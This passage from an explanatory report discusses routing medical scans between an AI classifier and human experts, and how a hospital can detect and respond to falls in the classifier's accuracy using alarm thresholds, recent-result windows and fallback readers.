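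New people can also join the pool of human experts. Strong and colleagues tested their system with simulated doctors whose specialities were absent from training, and report a relative improvement of up to 28% over earlier methods. The system compares the classifier's confidence with the doctor's estimated accuracy on each class, so it doesn't need training on similar doctors.

### Noticing a change and responding to it

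An operator can easily monitor the mix of contexts by counting how often each one occurs. Monitoring accuracy requires cases with known outcomes, sorted by agent and context. The hospital's overall accuracy would fall if rare scans became more common or if the classifier got worse, but only the second change would require a new rule.

The hospital should monitor the classifier's accuracy on common scans and raise an alarm when it falls below the human's 0.85. Suppose the hospital checks the last 100 common scans and raises the alarm if the classifier got fewer than 85 right. It would miss a fall to 0.75 only about 1% of the time, and would have almost no false alarms while the true accuracy was 0.95. Reliably detecting a fall to 0.83 would take about 2,000 scans, but missing it would lower overall accuracy by only 1.4 points.

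This alarm relies on the assumption that the human would still score 0.85 on common scans, which nobody can check if the human never reads any. Mou and colleagues note the same limitation in their own system, which can't detect that a tired expert has recovered once it has stopped deferring to that expert. They suggest deferring to the expert occasionally to check. They also warn that employers could use records of an expert's results to monitor individual workers, and they would restrict the records to deciding who gets which case.

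True outcomes can take months to arrive, so some researchers try to estimate accuracy without them. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) reports that some measures of classifiers' confidence closely track their accuracy on new data. But *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) reports that on Amazon reviews, where accuracy varied little between product categories, the best methods' rankings had a correlation of only 0.35 to 0.39 with the true ones. When the researchers ran a similar test with artificially widened differences in accuracy, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.8. Such methods might detect a 20-point drop in accuracy, but they are unlikely to show which of two agents is better when the gap is small.

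Confidence cut-offs need separate checking. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), a fake-news classifier still ranked articles on unfamiliar topics fairly well, but its cut-off score for calling an article fake had become unusable. The DeepMind fact-checking rule, with its confidence cut-off of 0.62, could fail in the same way. The AI might still be less confident about harder sentences, but 0.62 might no longer mark the point at which people start to do better.

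Old results delay a router's response to a real change in accuracy. Suppose a router averages all the results it has, and the classifier read 950 of 1,000 common scans correctly before its accuracy fell to 0.75. The average stays above 0.85 for another 1,000 common scans, and the hospital loses about 100 correct readings. An average of only the latest 200 results would cross 0.85 after about 100 scans. It would also be noisier, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points at an accuracy of 0.95, compared with 0.7 for 1,000 results, so a very short window would make the router switch readers because of noise. The tree model that Wu and colleagues use would also adapt slowly because it samples from an agent's entire record.

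While it collects new results, the hospital can stop routing and use a single reader. It should base that choice on recent evidence. The classifier was the best fixed agent before the new scanner arrived, but using it alone now would give an accuracy of 0.705, which is even worse than the outdated rule. Using the human alone would give 0.835. Without recent evidence, the reader whose accuracy varies less is safer if the mix changes. The human's accuracy can't fall below 0.80 whatever the mix, while the classifier's could fall to 0.60.

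An operator who routes by type of question can suspend routing only for types that have set off an alarm, and can send types the router has never seen to the best single model. No router that Torti and colleagues tested was more accurate than that model on a new dataset, so the operator would probably lose little accuracy.
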